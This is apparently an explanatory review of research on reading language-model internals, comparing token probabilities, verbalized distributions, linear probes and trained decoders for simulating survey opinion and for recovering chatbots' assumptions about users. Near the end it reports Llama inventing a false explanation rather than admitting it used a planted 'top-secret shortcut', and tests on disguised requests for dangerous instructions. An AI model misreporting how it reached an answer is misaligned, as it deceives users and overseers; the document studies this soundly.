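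The distance is again the total variation distance. For the verbalized distribution, the differences from the survey are 0.3, 2.3, 6.2, 10.1 and 1.3 percentage points. These total 20.2, and half of that is a distance of 0.10. Both predictions give the highest probability to the survey's most common answer, but the token probabilities are so concentrated on it that giving every option 20% would be closer to the survey, with a distance of 0.33.

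Meister and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. They asked the models for the views of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country, using political and social surveys and ratings of how likely people were to read each of 235 books. On average, GPT-4's token probabilities were 0.550 away from the real answers, while its verbalized distributions were 0.229 away. Giving every option an equal share was also more accurate than the token probabilities, at 0.363.

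Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate the answers to the American questions. The workers' estimates had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalized distributions. As the researchers point out, nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about other people, so doing slightly better than those guesses is a modest achievement.

These results are consistent with the rule that an answer can't contain more information than the logits behind it. A verbalized distribution comes from a different prompt, and the model computes new hidden states and logits for each number it writes, so the logits for a single-letter answer don't limit what it can write there.

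### Why the probabilities are so sharp

The prompt is part of the reason. For the token-probability methods, Ahnert and colleagues told the model to reply only with "the most probable answer option". If half of a group chooses one option and the rest split among four others, a model that has learned this split and follows the instruction should put nearly all its probability on the most popular option. Generative classification had the same problem with film genres.

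The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Meister and colleagues asked the model to simulate an answer from the group and still got sharp probabilities. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to give the most common answer because it is the most likely to be right. If a share p(i) of people hold opinion i and the model gives that opinion with probability q(i), the chance of matching a random person is:

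U = Σ p(i) q(i)

The share of people whose answers the model matches is highest when it always gives the most common opinion. In the abortion example, always answering "a personal choice" matches 50% of people, while answering in the survey's proportions matches 33%.

This argument applies to training that rewards correct answers, but not to ordinary next-token training, which rewards a model for the log-probability it assigns to the text that follows. The best strategy there is to match the true proportions. The argument therefore fits post-training better, which agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning makes token probabilities sharper. Training on records of human behaviour seems to have the opposite effect. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models underestimated how varied people's responses are. Models trained on such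 records preserved more of the variety, but were often worse at predicting individuals.

Sampling from the model repeatedly doesn't avoid the problem, because the samples follow the same sharp probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that when a model was asked repeatedly to name one travel destination, nearly all its answers were the same, whereas a single distribution that the model wrote out covered about 35 destinations. Someone who needs individual simulated answers can ask the model for the percentages once and draw from them with a random-number generator.

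### Verbalized distributions can be too flat

Later researchers adopted verbalized distributions because of Meister and colleagues' results. Ahnert and colleagues included the method, and Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used it in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* to compare models with the populations of 66 countries and regions.

A year after the 66-country comparison, the same team found a problem with the method. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured how evenly each readout spreads its answers, using normalized entropy, where 1 means equal shares. Across six models and three sets of questions, the entropy averaged 0.32 for token probabilities, 0.85 for the percentages the models wrote out, and 0.75 for people. The written percentages were more even than people's answers, but much closer to them than the token probabilities were.

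A good match can make a model seem to understand a country it knows little about. OLMo-3.1-32B's verbalized distributions matched Mongolia second best of all the countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a fairly flat guess scores well. The researchers had suggested in their 2025 study that models might have picked up Mongolian opinion indirectly, for instance from regional media.

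Verbalized distributions were also no better at identifying a country's most common answer. On a score that gives partial credit for choosing a nearby point on the scale, the averages for three models were 0.788 for verbalized distributions and 0.787 for token probabilities. The advantage of verbalized distributions on these questions was in predicting the spread of answers. The two readouts gave the highest probability to different answers on 37% of the questions, so a verbalized distribution doesn't reliably show which answer the model would give if it had to choose one.

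Liu and colleagues also compared how closely each model matched opinions in 11 countries with its score on a test of everyday knowledge about those countries. The correlation was higher for token probabilities than for written answers in nine of twelve comparisons. This is weak evidence because there were so few countries, but it is another reason not to treat a close match as proof that a model knows a country.

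The proposed solution is a weighted average of the two distributions, with weights chosen so that its top answer usually matches that of the logits. The top answers matched 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for verbalized distributions alone. But the average distance from human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338, so verbalized distributions alone are better if the only goal is to estimate public opinion.

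### Rescaling the logits

In the abortion example, dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 gives the five options probabilities of 7.4%, 20.0%, 14.4%, 54.5% and 3.8%. The distance from the survey falls from 0.43 to 0.05, which is smaller than the verbalized distribution's distance.

This works because the invented logits already rank the options in nearly the right order, which real logits may not do. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's top answer changed from "a personal choice" to the exceptions for rape, incest and danger to life when they added religion to descriptions that already gave sex, race and education. If we swap the logits of those two options in the example, no temperature brings the distance below 0.28.

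Meister and colleagues tested rescaling on three models, choosing the temperature that brought the probabilities closest to the human answers.

| Average distance from human answers | Token probabilities | Rescaled | Verbalized distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.244 |

Rescaling closed 97% of the gap for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4, but only 10% for Llama. The Llama result is suspicious. A very high temperature gives all options nearly equal shares, so a well-chosen temperature should never do worse than equal shares, which had a distance of 0.363. On the international questions, rescaling increased Llama's distance from 0.455 to 0.491, which leaving the temperature at 1 would have avoided. The search may not have tried high enough temperatures, or some options may have had no recorded probability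 to rescale, so the result doesn't show that Llama's logits can't be corrected.

The GPT results have a different weakness, because the researchers chose each temperature using the same human answers they tested it on. A verbalized distribution doesn't require those answers. Liu and colleagues instead tried fixed temperatures up to 2. For Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1, the average distance on American opinion questions was still about 0.47 at a temperature of 2.

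Changing the temperature at which a model samples its answers has not helped much either. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), three temperature settings gave answers with almost the same average and spread. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature above the default moved the correlations between answers to different questionnaires further from the human ones for all three models.

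There are also more flexible corrections. On an ordered scale, a higher temperature usually pulls the average answer towards the middle, so a group that strongly agrees seems more moderate. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, avoid this by adding a second adjustment:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β r(k))

Here p(k) is the original probability of option k, r(k) is its position on the scale, and T is the temperature. Abels and colleagues choose β so that the average answer stays the same while the spread increases. They set the temperature for each question using only the other questions, and the corrected answers varied about as much as people's. This shows that a correction can carry over to new questions, but they didn't compare the result with verbalized distributions.

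*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested three corrections on a related task, predicting what share of people would assign each emotion to a text. The best correction adjusted each emotion's predicted share separately and could do so nonlinearly. The corrected predictions still matched people's answers less closely than the predictions of a model fine-tuned for the task.

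Ahnert and colleagues varied the temperature for three of their written methods but did not rescale the token probabilities. No one in these studies fitted a correction on one group of questions and then compared the corrected probabilities with verbalized distributions on another group. Until someone does, rescaling logits is mainly an option for researchers who already have human answers to similar questions.

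## Reading a user's age, gender and education from hidden states

Chatbot users seldom describe themselves, but their questions and writing style can suggest their age, gender or education. Several teams have trained linear probes to read such attributes from a chatbot's hidden states, often with accuracies above 90%. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain this information. To show that they contain more of it than the model's output does, a study also has to ask the model about the user or read its token probabilities on the same conversations, and few have done so.

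### A dashboard of the user's profile

Most of this work goes back to Chen, Wu and colleagues' *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They found no suitable set of real conversations labelled with users' attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user played a role, such as a man or an older adult. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the roles from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned roles 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socio-economic status.

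The team then added the start of a chatbot message, "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation, ran the text through Llama-2-Chat-13B and took the hidden state of the last token. They trained linear probes on these hidden states to tell each category of user, such as adolescents, from the others. On held-out conversations, the probes' best accuracy was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socio-economic status.

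The next token after that sentence would have been the model's own answer, so the logits for that answer were available at the position where the probe read the hidden state. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the probe with those logits or with asking the model about the user. They argued that models explain their own outputs unreliably, which is true, but answering a question about the user's age doesn't require the model to explain its outputs.

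The researchers did test whether the hidden states affect the replies, by **steering** the model, which means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to its hidden state while it writes. For each question, they produced two replies steered in opposite directions, for example towards high and low socio-economic status. GPT-4 matched the replies to the directions correctly for 80% to 93% of questions, depending on the attribute, where guessing would give 50%. A second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's message, read the attributes slightly less accurately but steered better, raising the success rate to between 93% and 100%. In one case, steering towards low status made the chatbot claim that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before.

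The dashboard displayed the probes' readings beside the chat and let users correct them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all the participants had degrees, nearly all were under 35, and 11 of the 19 were women. Guessing "adult woman with a college education" for everyone would have averaged about 86%, assuming nobody was over 64.

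The readings were also less accurate for women (58.6% over all turns) than for men (70.4%). One man received suggestions for dresses while the chatbot's internal profile identified him as a woman, so a reading can be wrong about the user and still match how the model responds to them.

### How much the words reveal

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) added the text-only baseline that the original study lacked, a simple classifier that counts short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations.

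| Attribute | Linear probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socio-economic status | 97% | 96% |

The classifier did about as well with only the user's side of the conversation. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style of role-play.

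Chen and colleagues had noted that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply reading the raw text. But accuracy could also rise because deeper layers gather scattered verbal cues into a form that a linear probe can use. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user, because the conversations were written to give the attribute away. The steering results are better evidence, since counting words can't change a reply. But steering pushes the hidden state hard in one direction, so its effects may not show how much the model relies on that direction in an ordinary chat.

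Probes that read the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2 also passed this kind of test, recovering 63% to 77% of the variation in location that the spelling of the place names left unexplained.

### Names, jobs and sports

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) avoided role-play by having simulated users state their attributes. A typical prompt is "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". Mentioning the neighbour trains the probe to distinguish the user from other people. Across 2,500 such prompts, the probes' AUC for gender, race and class was above 0.98 in the three largest models (14 to 24 billion parameters) and above 0.92 in a 1-billion-parameter model.

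Those scores are unsurprising, because the user has just stated the answer. A more informative test applied the same probes to users who mentioned only a name, a job or something they liked. For Magistral, the largest model, the AUC was 0.989 for predicting gender from first names and 0.984 for predicting race from last names. In the three largest models, the gender reading for a job had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.87 with women's share of the workers in that job in the United States. The class reading correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.40 to 0.70.

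The probes learned from what users said about themselves, so the link between a job and a gender most likely comes from the model. In the smallest model, whose training data is public, the gender readings for jobs also followed the gender balance of the people in that data.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't ask the models to state the same attributes. Their closest test was of GPT-5, which refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". When its memory included sports associated with men, it chose the stereotypically male job from a pair 82.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for sports associated with women. The researchers interpret this as GPT-5 acting on an inferred gender. However, they had no access to its hidden states, and the sport could have affected the choice of job without any inference about the user.

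### Four readouts of the same conversations

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) compared four readouts on the same conversations in three models, a comparison the other two studies lack. In one set of conversations, the simulated user first states an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") and then asks about neutral topics such as bread or water for six rounds.

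The researchers then inserted the sentence from the dashboard study. They read the hidden state with a linear probe and used the token probabilities to see which group's name was most likely to come next. They also asked the model directly ("What is my age?") and indirectly ("What are some games appropriate for my age?"). They counted a written answer as right if it mentioned only the correct group. The table shows their results at the end of the conversation, averaged over age, gender, race and socio-economic status.

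| Share correct | Linear probe | Token probabilities | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 88% | 28% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 92% | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69% | 87% | 9% | 31% |

For Gemma and OLMo, most of the gap is between the token probabilities and the written answers. For socio-economic status, Gemma's probe was right 99.8% of the time and its token probabilities 100%, but its written answers to the direct question were never correct. Llama's were correct 97.4% of the time.

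The difference seems to come mainly from what the models leave out of their answers. Of Gemma's answers to indirect questions about age, roughly 38% mentioned only the right group, 56% mentioned no group, 5% mentioned several, and only 0.4% named a single wrong group. The keyword scoring also misses less explicit signs, such as Llama recommending "budget-friendly" options to users with low incomes.

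OLMo's token probabilities outperformed its probe, but the comparison isn't quite even because the probe could also predict "no information", whereas the token probabilities always had to favour some group.

In another set, the user gives no personal details but talks about things stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup. After stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, up from 7.4% after neutral ones, and the token probabilities rose from 0.8% to 98.4%. Gemma never gave that answer when asked directly, and no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2.4% of its direct answers.

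Declining to answer is reasonable here, because someone who likes miso soup isn't necessarily Asian. But the assumption can still affect other replies. When a user who had talked about such things asked Llama for a story about a festival from their culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes could override what users had said about themselves. When a man talked about stereotypically female interests, the share of conversations in which the probe on Gemma's hidden states classified him as male fell from 99.8% to 55.8%. Steering the hidden states towards the stated group largely corrected this, and made that group's name the most probable in more than 77% of conversations. When users had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" didn't help, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

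### Equal evidence from an unequal starting point

After the stereotypically Asian conversations, Llama's readouts differed. The probe classified the user as Asian 24.6% of the time, and 25.8% of the indirect answers mentioned only that group, but "Asian" was the most probable group name in just 0.8% of conversations. In neutral conversations, "white" was the most probable name 99.6% of the time. With so strong a default, "Asian" could become much more probable and still rank below "white", and a score that counts only the most probable name would not show the change.

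A gender probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, shows how this happens. It turns its score s into a probability that the user is male:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

| Message | Score | Probability of male | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | +2.75 | 0.94 | |
| "As a dad of three" | +5.5 | 0.996 | +2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0 | 0.50 | −2.75 |

"Dad" and "mum" move the score by the same amount in opposite directions. "Dad" multiplies the odds that the user is male by about 16, and "mum" divides them by about 16. In percentages, however, "dad" adds less than 6 points and "mum" takes away 44. A reading of 50% for a mother of three means that "mum" has cancelled a strong male default, though it could be mistaken for a sign that the word had no effect. Subtracting the neutral score from each reading makes the two effects comparable.

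The default also affects which predictions change. Adding one emoji moved the score by 0.62 on average, which would lower a neutral reading only from 0.94 to 0.89. It changed the predicted gender in 15% of the messages tested, always from male to female, because nearly every message started out as male and few could change in the other direction. Results for single phrases are weak evidence, though. "My husband and I" read as slightly more male (0.97) than "My wife and I" (0.95).

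The male default may come from the probe rather than the model. The probe followed the method of the dashboard study, whose training conversations were all written to reveal a gender, so none of them resembled a neutral message. Token probabilities can show the opposite default. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, Llama-3.1-8B always gave the highest probability to a female term.

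### Asking a small model for the user's age

In an informal experiment with the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a researcher trained probes on 600 of the role-played conversations about age. Some of the probes were about 95% accurate. When the researcher asked the model whether the user was a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult, its answer was nearly always "child".

The second test was whether the model could act on the user's age without naming it. The prompt assigned a random six-character code to each age group and told the model to include the matching code in its reply. Accuracy was again low, though highest for children. Steering the hidden states towards the correct age group made both the stated ages and the codes more accurate, while steering away from it made the results worse.

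A skewed default could explain much of the model's failure to report the user's age, so the failure doesn't show that the age is in the hidden states but unavailable to the output. The model answered "child" for almost everyone, much like the model that answered YES to every logic question, whose logits still contained most of the information. The experiment didn't read the logits of the four age groups, so it can't rule out the same explanation here. The steering result is also weaker than it looks, because someone has to know the right age group to steer towards it, and the intervention therefore partly supplies the answer. It shows that the probe's direction can influence what the model writes, but not that the model can retrieve the age by itself.

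### What a request requires

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with asking for judgements about the user's request rather than about the user. A chatbot that can use tools has to work out whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether carrying it out changes anything, as booking a flight does. These three yes/no distinctions give eight classes of request.

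They trained a linear probe for each distinction on 1,600 labelled requests, using the hidden state just before the model replies. They also gave the same models the definitions and four worked examples and asked them to classify the requests in words. A prediction counted as correct only if all three parts were right.

| Share of 920 requests correct | Linear probes | Best text-only classifier | Asking the model |
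|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

The probes were 25 to 38 percentage points more accurate than asking the model. For Llama, the probes were right and the written answer wrong on 29.6% of requests, while the reverse was true on 3.6%. Choo and colleagues call this pattern "structured but silent", meaning that the hidden states contain the classification but the model doesn't reliably express it.

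However, a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences also beat every model's written answers. For Llama, it scored 18 points higher than the written answers, while the probes scored 26 points higher. The classifier learned from the same 1,600 examples as the probes, while the models were given four, so much of the gap may come from practice with the researchers' definitions. Under those definitions, for instance, "find a hotel" changes nothing, even if the user plainly means to book one.

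The remaining 8 points are better evidence that the hidden states help, and a test on misleadingly worded requests supports this. For example, one request mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that it needs outside information, but the number it asks for is already in the request. On 220 such requests, the probes got 58% to 62% right, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. The researchers didn't report written classifications for these requests, and they didn't read the logits of the answers in either test. More worked examples or a corrected cut-off might therefore close part of the gap.

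### Real conversations

Probes trained on invented users do much worse on real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. The probes' F1 scores were 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but fell to about 0.4 on real conversations, where the labels came from the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user.

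Probes trained on real conversations still recover users' actual traits with limited accuracy. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of chats, about 34,500 conversations in total, whose participants had reported their own age, gender, education and other details. Linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B generally did better than always guessing the most common group, but the best F1 scores were only around 0.40 with all groups included and 0.70 with two groups of equal size.

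Asking a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to classify the users in one of the collections didn't work well either. It beat always giving the most common answer only for gender (an F1 score of 0.59 against 0.50) and English proficiency (0.70 against 0.59). It guessed "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often.

A single chat may contain too little evidence about the person, but it can still influence the advice they get. When the researchers added a question about what salary to ask for, the recommendation differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but the average difference between demographic groups never exceeded $883. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did.

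These results don't show whether a probe or a direct question works better on real users, because the probes ran on Gemma and Llama while the questions went to Kimi.

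## Whether a readout matches the facts or the model's assumptions about the user

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce read a model's hidden states and also questioned the model about the same real conversations. They judged a readout by whether it matched the model's assumptions about the user rather than the facts. A model can be wrong about a user and still base its replies on the mistake, so a readout that gets the user right may miss what the model has assumed.

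The readout was a second language model, trained to answer questions about Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. On real chats, it identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when Llama was asked directly. In 73% of cases, it matched the gender Llama had assumed. Asking Llama directly often worked well for other attributes.

### Measuring what a model assumes

Suppose a chatbot treats 30 out of 100 users as the wrong gender. A perfect readout of its assumptions would be right about only 70 of the users. A linear probe that was right about 90 would look better, but it would have to disagree with the chatbot's assumptions about at least 20 users. The probe would be better for learning about the users, but we would want the perfect readout to find out why the chatbot recommends dresses to a man.

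Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on each simulated user's role, and the conversations made that role obvious, so the probes couldn't separate the facts about a user from the model's assumptions. In real conversations, the two differ more often.

Choi and colleagues therefore measure a model's revealed belief, which they infer from its answers to later requests. If a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model recommends a centre in Tokyo, it has probably assumed the user is Japanese. But an American living in Tokyo would need the same centre, so the method combines several replies.

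GPT-4.1-mini judges what each reply assumes. It sees the conversation and a lettered list of possible values, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and the researchers read the probabilities of the letters. They repeat this with the options in different orders. For N replies and M orders, the score for a value a, such as "Japanese", is:

p(a) = (1/NM) Σ p(letter for a | reply, order)

If the judge gives "Japanese" an average of 90% for one reply and 60% for another, its score is 75%. The value with the highest score counts as the model's belief.

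A follow-up request meant to reveal a model's assumption about the user can create that assumption. When the researchers asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the models almost always made the main character female. Neplenbroek and colleagues had found a similar female default in Llama's token probabilities.

The real conversations came from PRISM, a collection of chats whose participants also filled in a survey about themselves. Only two requests worked well on them, one for a Wikipedia-style biography box and one for an imaginary obituary of the user. The researchers kept a conversation if both replies implied the same gender, whether or not that was the user's gender. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and for attributes other than gender, they found no requests without a heavy bias, so they could measure revealed beliefs on real conversations only for gender in one model.

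### A language model that reads hidden states

A separate linear probe has to be trained for each attribute, and it returns only a score. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced a readout that can answer open-ended questions in words. Choi and colleagues adapted it to questions about users.

They first run Llama on a conversation and copy the hidden states of the user's message. They then prompt a second copy of Llama, called the decoder, with one question mark for each token of the message, followed by a question such as what gender the model believes the user to be. The copied hidden states replace the vectors of the question marks, so the decoder receives them instead of the user's words. Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the decoder answers such questions correctly.

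The decoder is a second model that reads the first model's hidden states. To score it, the researchers use generative classification, listing the possible answers as lettered options and reading the decoder's logits for the letters. The decoder can have its own bias toward certain letters, which the researchers reduce by averaging over several wordings and option orders.

The training data, called SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, from marital status to how often someone exercises. Each example has a system prompt, a set of instructions the model reads before the user's message. One system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder gets only Llama's hidden states for the user's question. They can contain information about exercise because Llama has already read the system prompt.

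An example stayed in the data only if Llama's revealed belief matched the system prompt and the score for that value was more than 0.01 higher than without the system prompt. The second condition matters because Llama assumes by default that users are American, so without it, an example about an American user could pass even if the system prompt had no effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about 20% of examples (78,964 of 399,232) met both conditions. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 then checked the remaining examples again and wrote the questions and answers for training.

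Decoders trained without this filtering read attributes about as well or worse, and often got worse as training went on. But the filter keeps only examples in which Llama's belief is correct, so the decoder never trains on a mistaken assumption. Other data, such as PRISM, is therefore needed to test whether the decoder's output matches Llama's belief or the facts when the two differ.

### Results on real conversations

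The decoder was wrong about the user's gender in 39% of the PRISM conversations but differed from Llama's revealed belief in only 27%. If both figures come from the same conversations, the decoder matched a mistaken belief in at least 12% of them. Those readings would count as errors when scored against the facts, although they correctly describe how Llama treated the user.

Choi and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the true gender of other PRISM users. It predicted Llama's revealed beliefs less accurately than the decoder did, even though the decoder had trained on synthetic examples about gender and never on PRISM. This supports their argument that a linear probe trained on facts is a poor guide to what a model assumes. However, some of the gap may come from a difference in input, since the probe read only five tokens at the end of the prompt, from one middle layer, while the decoder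 read the user's whole last message.

The 73% also needs a baseline. If Llama's replies portrayed 65% of the users as one gender, always predicting that gender would match the replies 65% of the time. The 61% match with users' true gender isn't much better than a coin toss and is far below what linear probes reached on role-played chats.

With Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder's lead over asking was much larger, but all the scores were lower. The decoder identified the user's true gender with 0.47 accuracy, compared with 0.26 for an open question and 0.06 for a multiple-choice question. The researchers conclude that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

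These scores suggest that the model avoided answering "male" or "female" more than that it lacked information about the users. If men and women were about equally common, random guessing between those two answers would score about 0.5. To score 0.06, the model must almost always have favoured some other answer, such as "non-binary". The decoder's 0.47 is no better than random guessing, so it probably scored higher because it chose one of the two common answers more often. The result is therefore poor evidence that the decoder read the larger model's hidden states accurately.

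### When asking works as well

Asking Llama-3.1-8B worked best with multiple-choice questions, and it fell short mainly on gender. Choi and colleagues suggest that gender is more controversial to state than the other attributes, and that the small model may not have had enough refusal training to be reluctant to state the others.

Another test used 4,000 synthetic self-descriptions that hint at a user's gender, country, occupation or religion. For example, one user says they can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. The last three attributes had 62 or 63 possible values each, so lucky guesses would be rare. On these three, asking Llama-3.1-8B open questions was more accurate than using the decoder when the decoder's training had left out the attributes closest to those in the test. Asking also needs no training data, whereas the decoder learned from hundreds of thousands of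 questions and answers.

If asking fails, the model may have declined to state its assumption or been unable to. One way to check is to begin the reply for the model, for example with "I will base my response on the user's gender, which is", and read the probabilities of the next word. If the right word is the most probable, the information was available to the model's output. Choi and colleagues used this sentence to measure the effects of steering but didn't compare it with the decoder on PRISM, so we don't know how much it would have reduced the decoder's advantage.

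It could have removed a lot, since a similar sentence let Neplenbroek and colleagues read attributes that Gemma seldom stated when asked. Models therefore often seem to leave out of their answers assumptions about the user that they could state.

### Reading an assumption and changing it

A decoder could predict a model's behaviour from information the model doesn't use. Choi and colleagues therefore tested **control**, meaning whether changing what the decoder reads also changes how the model treats the user.

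Suppose Llama assumes that a user is Swiss, and the researchers want it to assume that the user is Lebanese. GPT-5.1 writes ten questions about the user, with answers that fit someone Lebanese. An optimiser then adjusts Llama's hidden states in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give those answers. The researchers put the adjusted hidden states back into Llama and check whether it now replies as if the user were Lebanese.

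They ran this test with several decoders.

| What the decoder reads | Reading | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from all layers | Good | Good for most pairs of values |
| Hidden states from one middle layer | About as good | Poor |
| Keys and values from all layers | About as good | Poor |
| Hidden states from all layers, after training on Pan and colleagues' more general data | Nearly perfect on the self-descriptions | Worse than with SynthSys |

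Keys and values are the vectors that attention uses to pass information between tokens. The last row shows most clearly that accurate reading doesn't guarantee control, because the control test used the same self-descriptions that this decoder read almost perfectly.

When the researchers optimised hidden states to change the middle-layer decoder's answers, those answers switched to the new value, but Llama's behaviour changed much less. Similarly, in the two-entry example from the first section, changing the second entry would reverse the linear probe's reading without changing the model's answer. An objective that rewards only a change in the decoder's answer does not penalise such changes.

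The failure may also have a simpler cause. Adjusting one layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and the tokens of Llama's reply can still pick up the original information from them. Adjusting every layer is a much larger intervention, so its greater effect on behaviour is unsurprising.

A second experiment suggests that the middle-layer decoder reads something relevant. The researchers identified the neurons with the most influence on Llama's assumptions about the user's country, 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea, and increased the activity of one set at a time. Increasing the activity of the France neurons made Llama more likely to fill in "France" in the kimchi eater's biography box, and the decoders' readings also moved towards France. The middle-layer decoder followed these changes as closely as the all-layer one, although neither had trained on anything like them.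 Its failure in the control test is therefore a good reason not to steer with it, though less reason to distrust its readings.

Even the all-layer decoder's readings didn't change at the same rate as Llama's replies during the optimisation. The readings changed almost at once and the replies gradually, so halfway through, the decoder could show a new assumption that Llama was not yet fully acting on. The readings matched the replies more closely for gender than for country.

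A dashboard that only displays a chatbot's assumptions about the user needs to read them accurately. If users can also correct the assumptions, the dashboard needs to control them too. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing tests of both accuracy and control doesn't prove that a readout has found the model's one true representation of the user, which may not exist. They aim instead to predict the model's behaviour under many different changes.

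### Tracing an answer to a few concepts

Because the decoder is itself a language model, it can produce a fluent answer without showing what in the hidden states led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make such answers easier to check. They placed an encoder between Llama-3.1-8B and the decoder, which reduces each token's hidden state a to a short list of concepts:

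a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁a + b scores the hidden state a against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W₂ maps the result to a new vector a′, which is all the decoder receives. The encoder doesn't take the question as input, so its selection of concepts can't be tailored to a particular answer.

Suppose the encoder could keep only two concepts and gave "female pronouns" a score of 4, "health" 3 and "retirement" 2. The decoder could use "female pronouns" to answer a question about the user's gender, but it would not have "retirement", the best clue to the user's age.

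The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on unlabeled web text. Llama processes 32 tokens of a passage, the encoder compresses the hidden states of the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on SynthSys, leaving out gender and age for testing. With at least 36 million tokens of web text, the system was about as accurate on those two attributes as a LatentQA decoder that received the full hidden states.

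An automated procedure describes each concept from the passages that activate it most. For a woman who asked about brain fog, the relevant concepts included words such as "her", "girl" and "she". For a man who asked about hormonal imbalances, they were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Someone checking the man's reading would have to guess that the names stand for maleness, so even a short list of concepts needs interpretation.

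Huang and colleagues also compared their system with asking Llama about things other than the user, and two of these tests help separate reluctance from inability. In one, they asked Llama for a very large prime number and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. But Llama could have quoted the hint from the prompt, and anyone reading the prompt could have found it without hidden states. Calling the shortcut "top-secret" probably encouraged Llama to hide it.

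In the other test, the text contained no clues to the answer. The researchers subtracted the hidden states of an unrelated paragraph from those of a paragraph about a concept, such as oceans or denim, and added the difference to the hidden states of the message "Hi." Across 58 concepts, their system named the added concept much more often than Llama or a LatentQA decoder did. This is better evidence of information that Llama can't report, although a concept inserted by researchers may behave differently from an assumption a model forms during a conversation.

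The short list of concepts can also leave out information that the decoder needs. In a test with disguised requests for dangerous instructions, the system recognised the harmful purpose in 50% of cases when the request was presented as a dream, while every other method scored below 30%. With a more complicated disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the system's score. The limit also made the system worse at revealing the secret hints.

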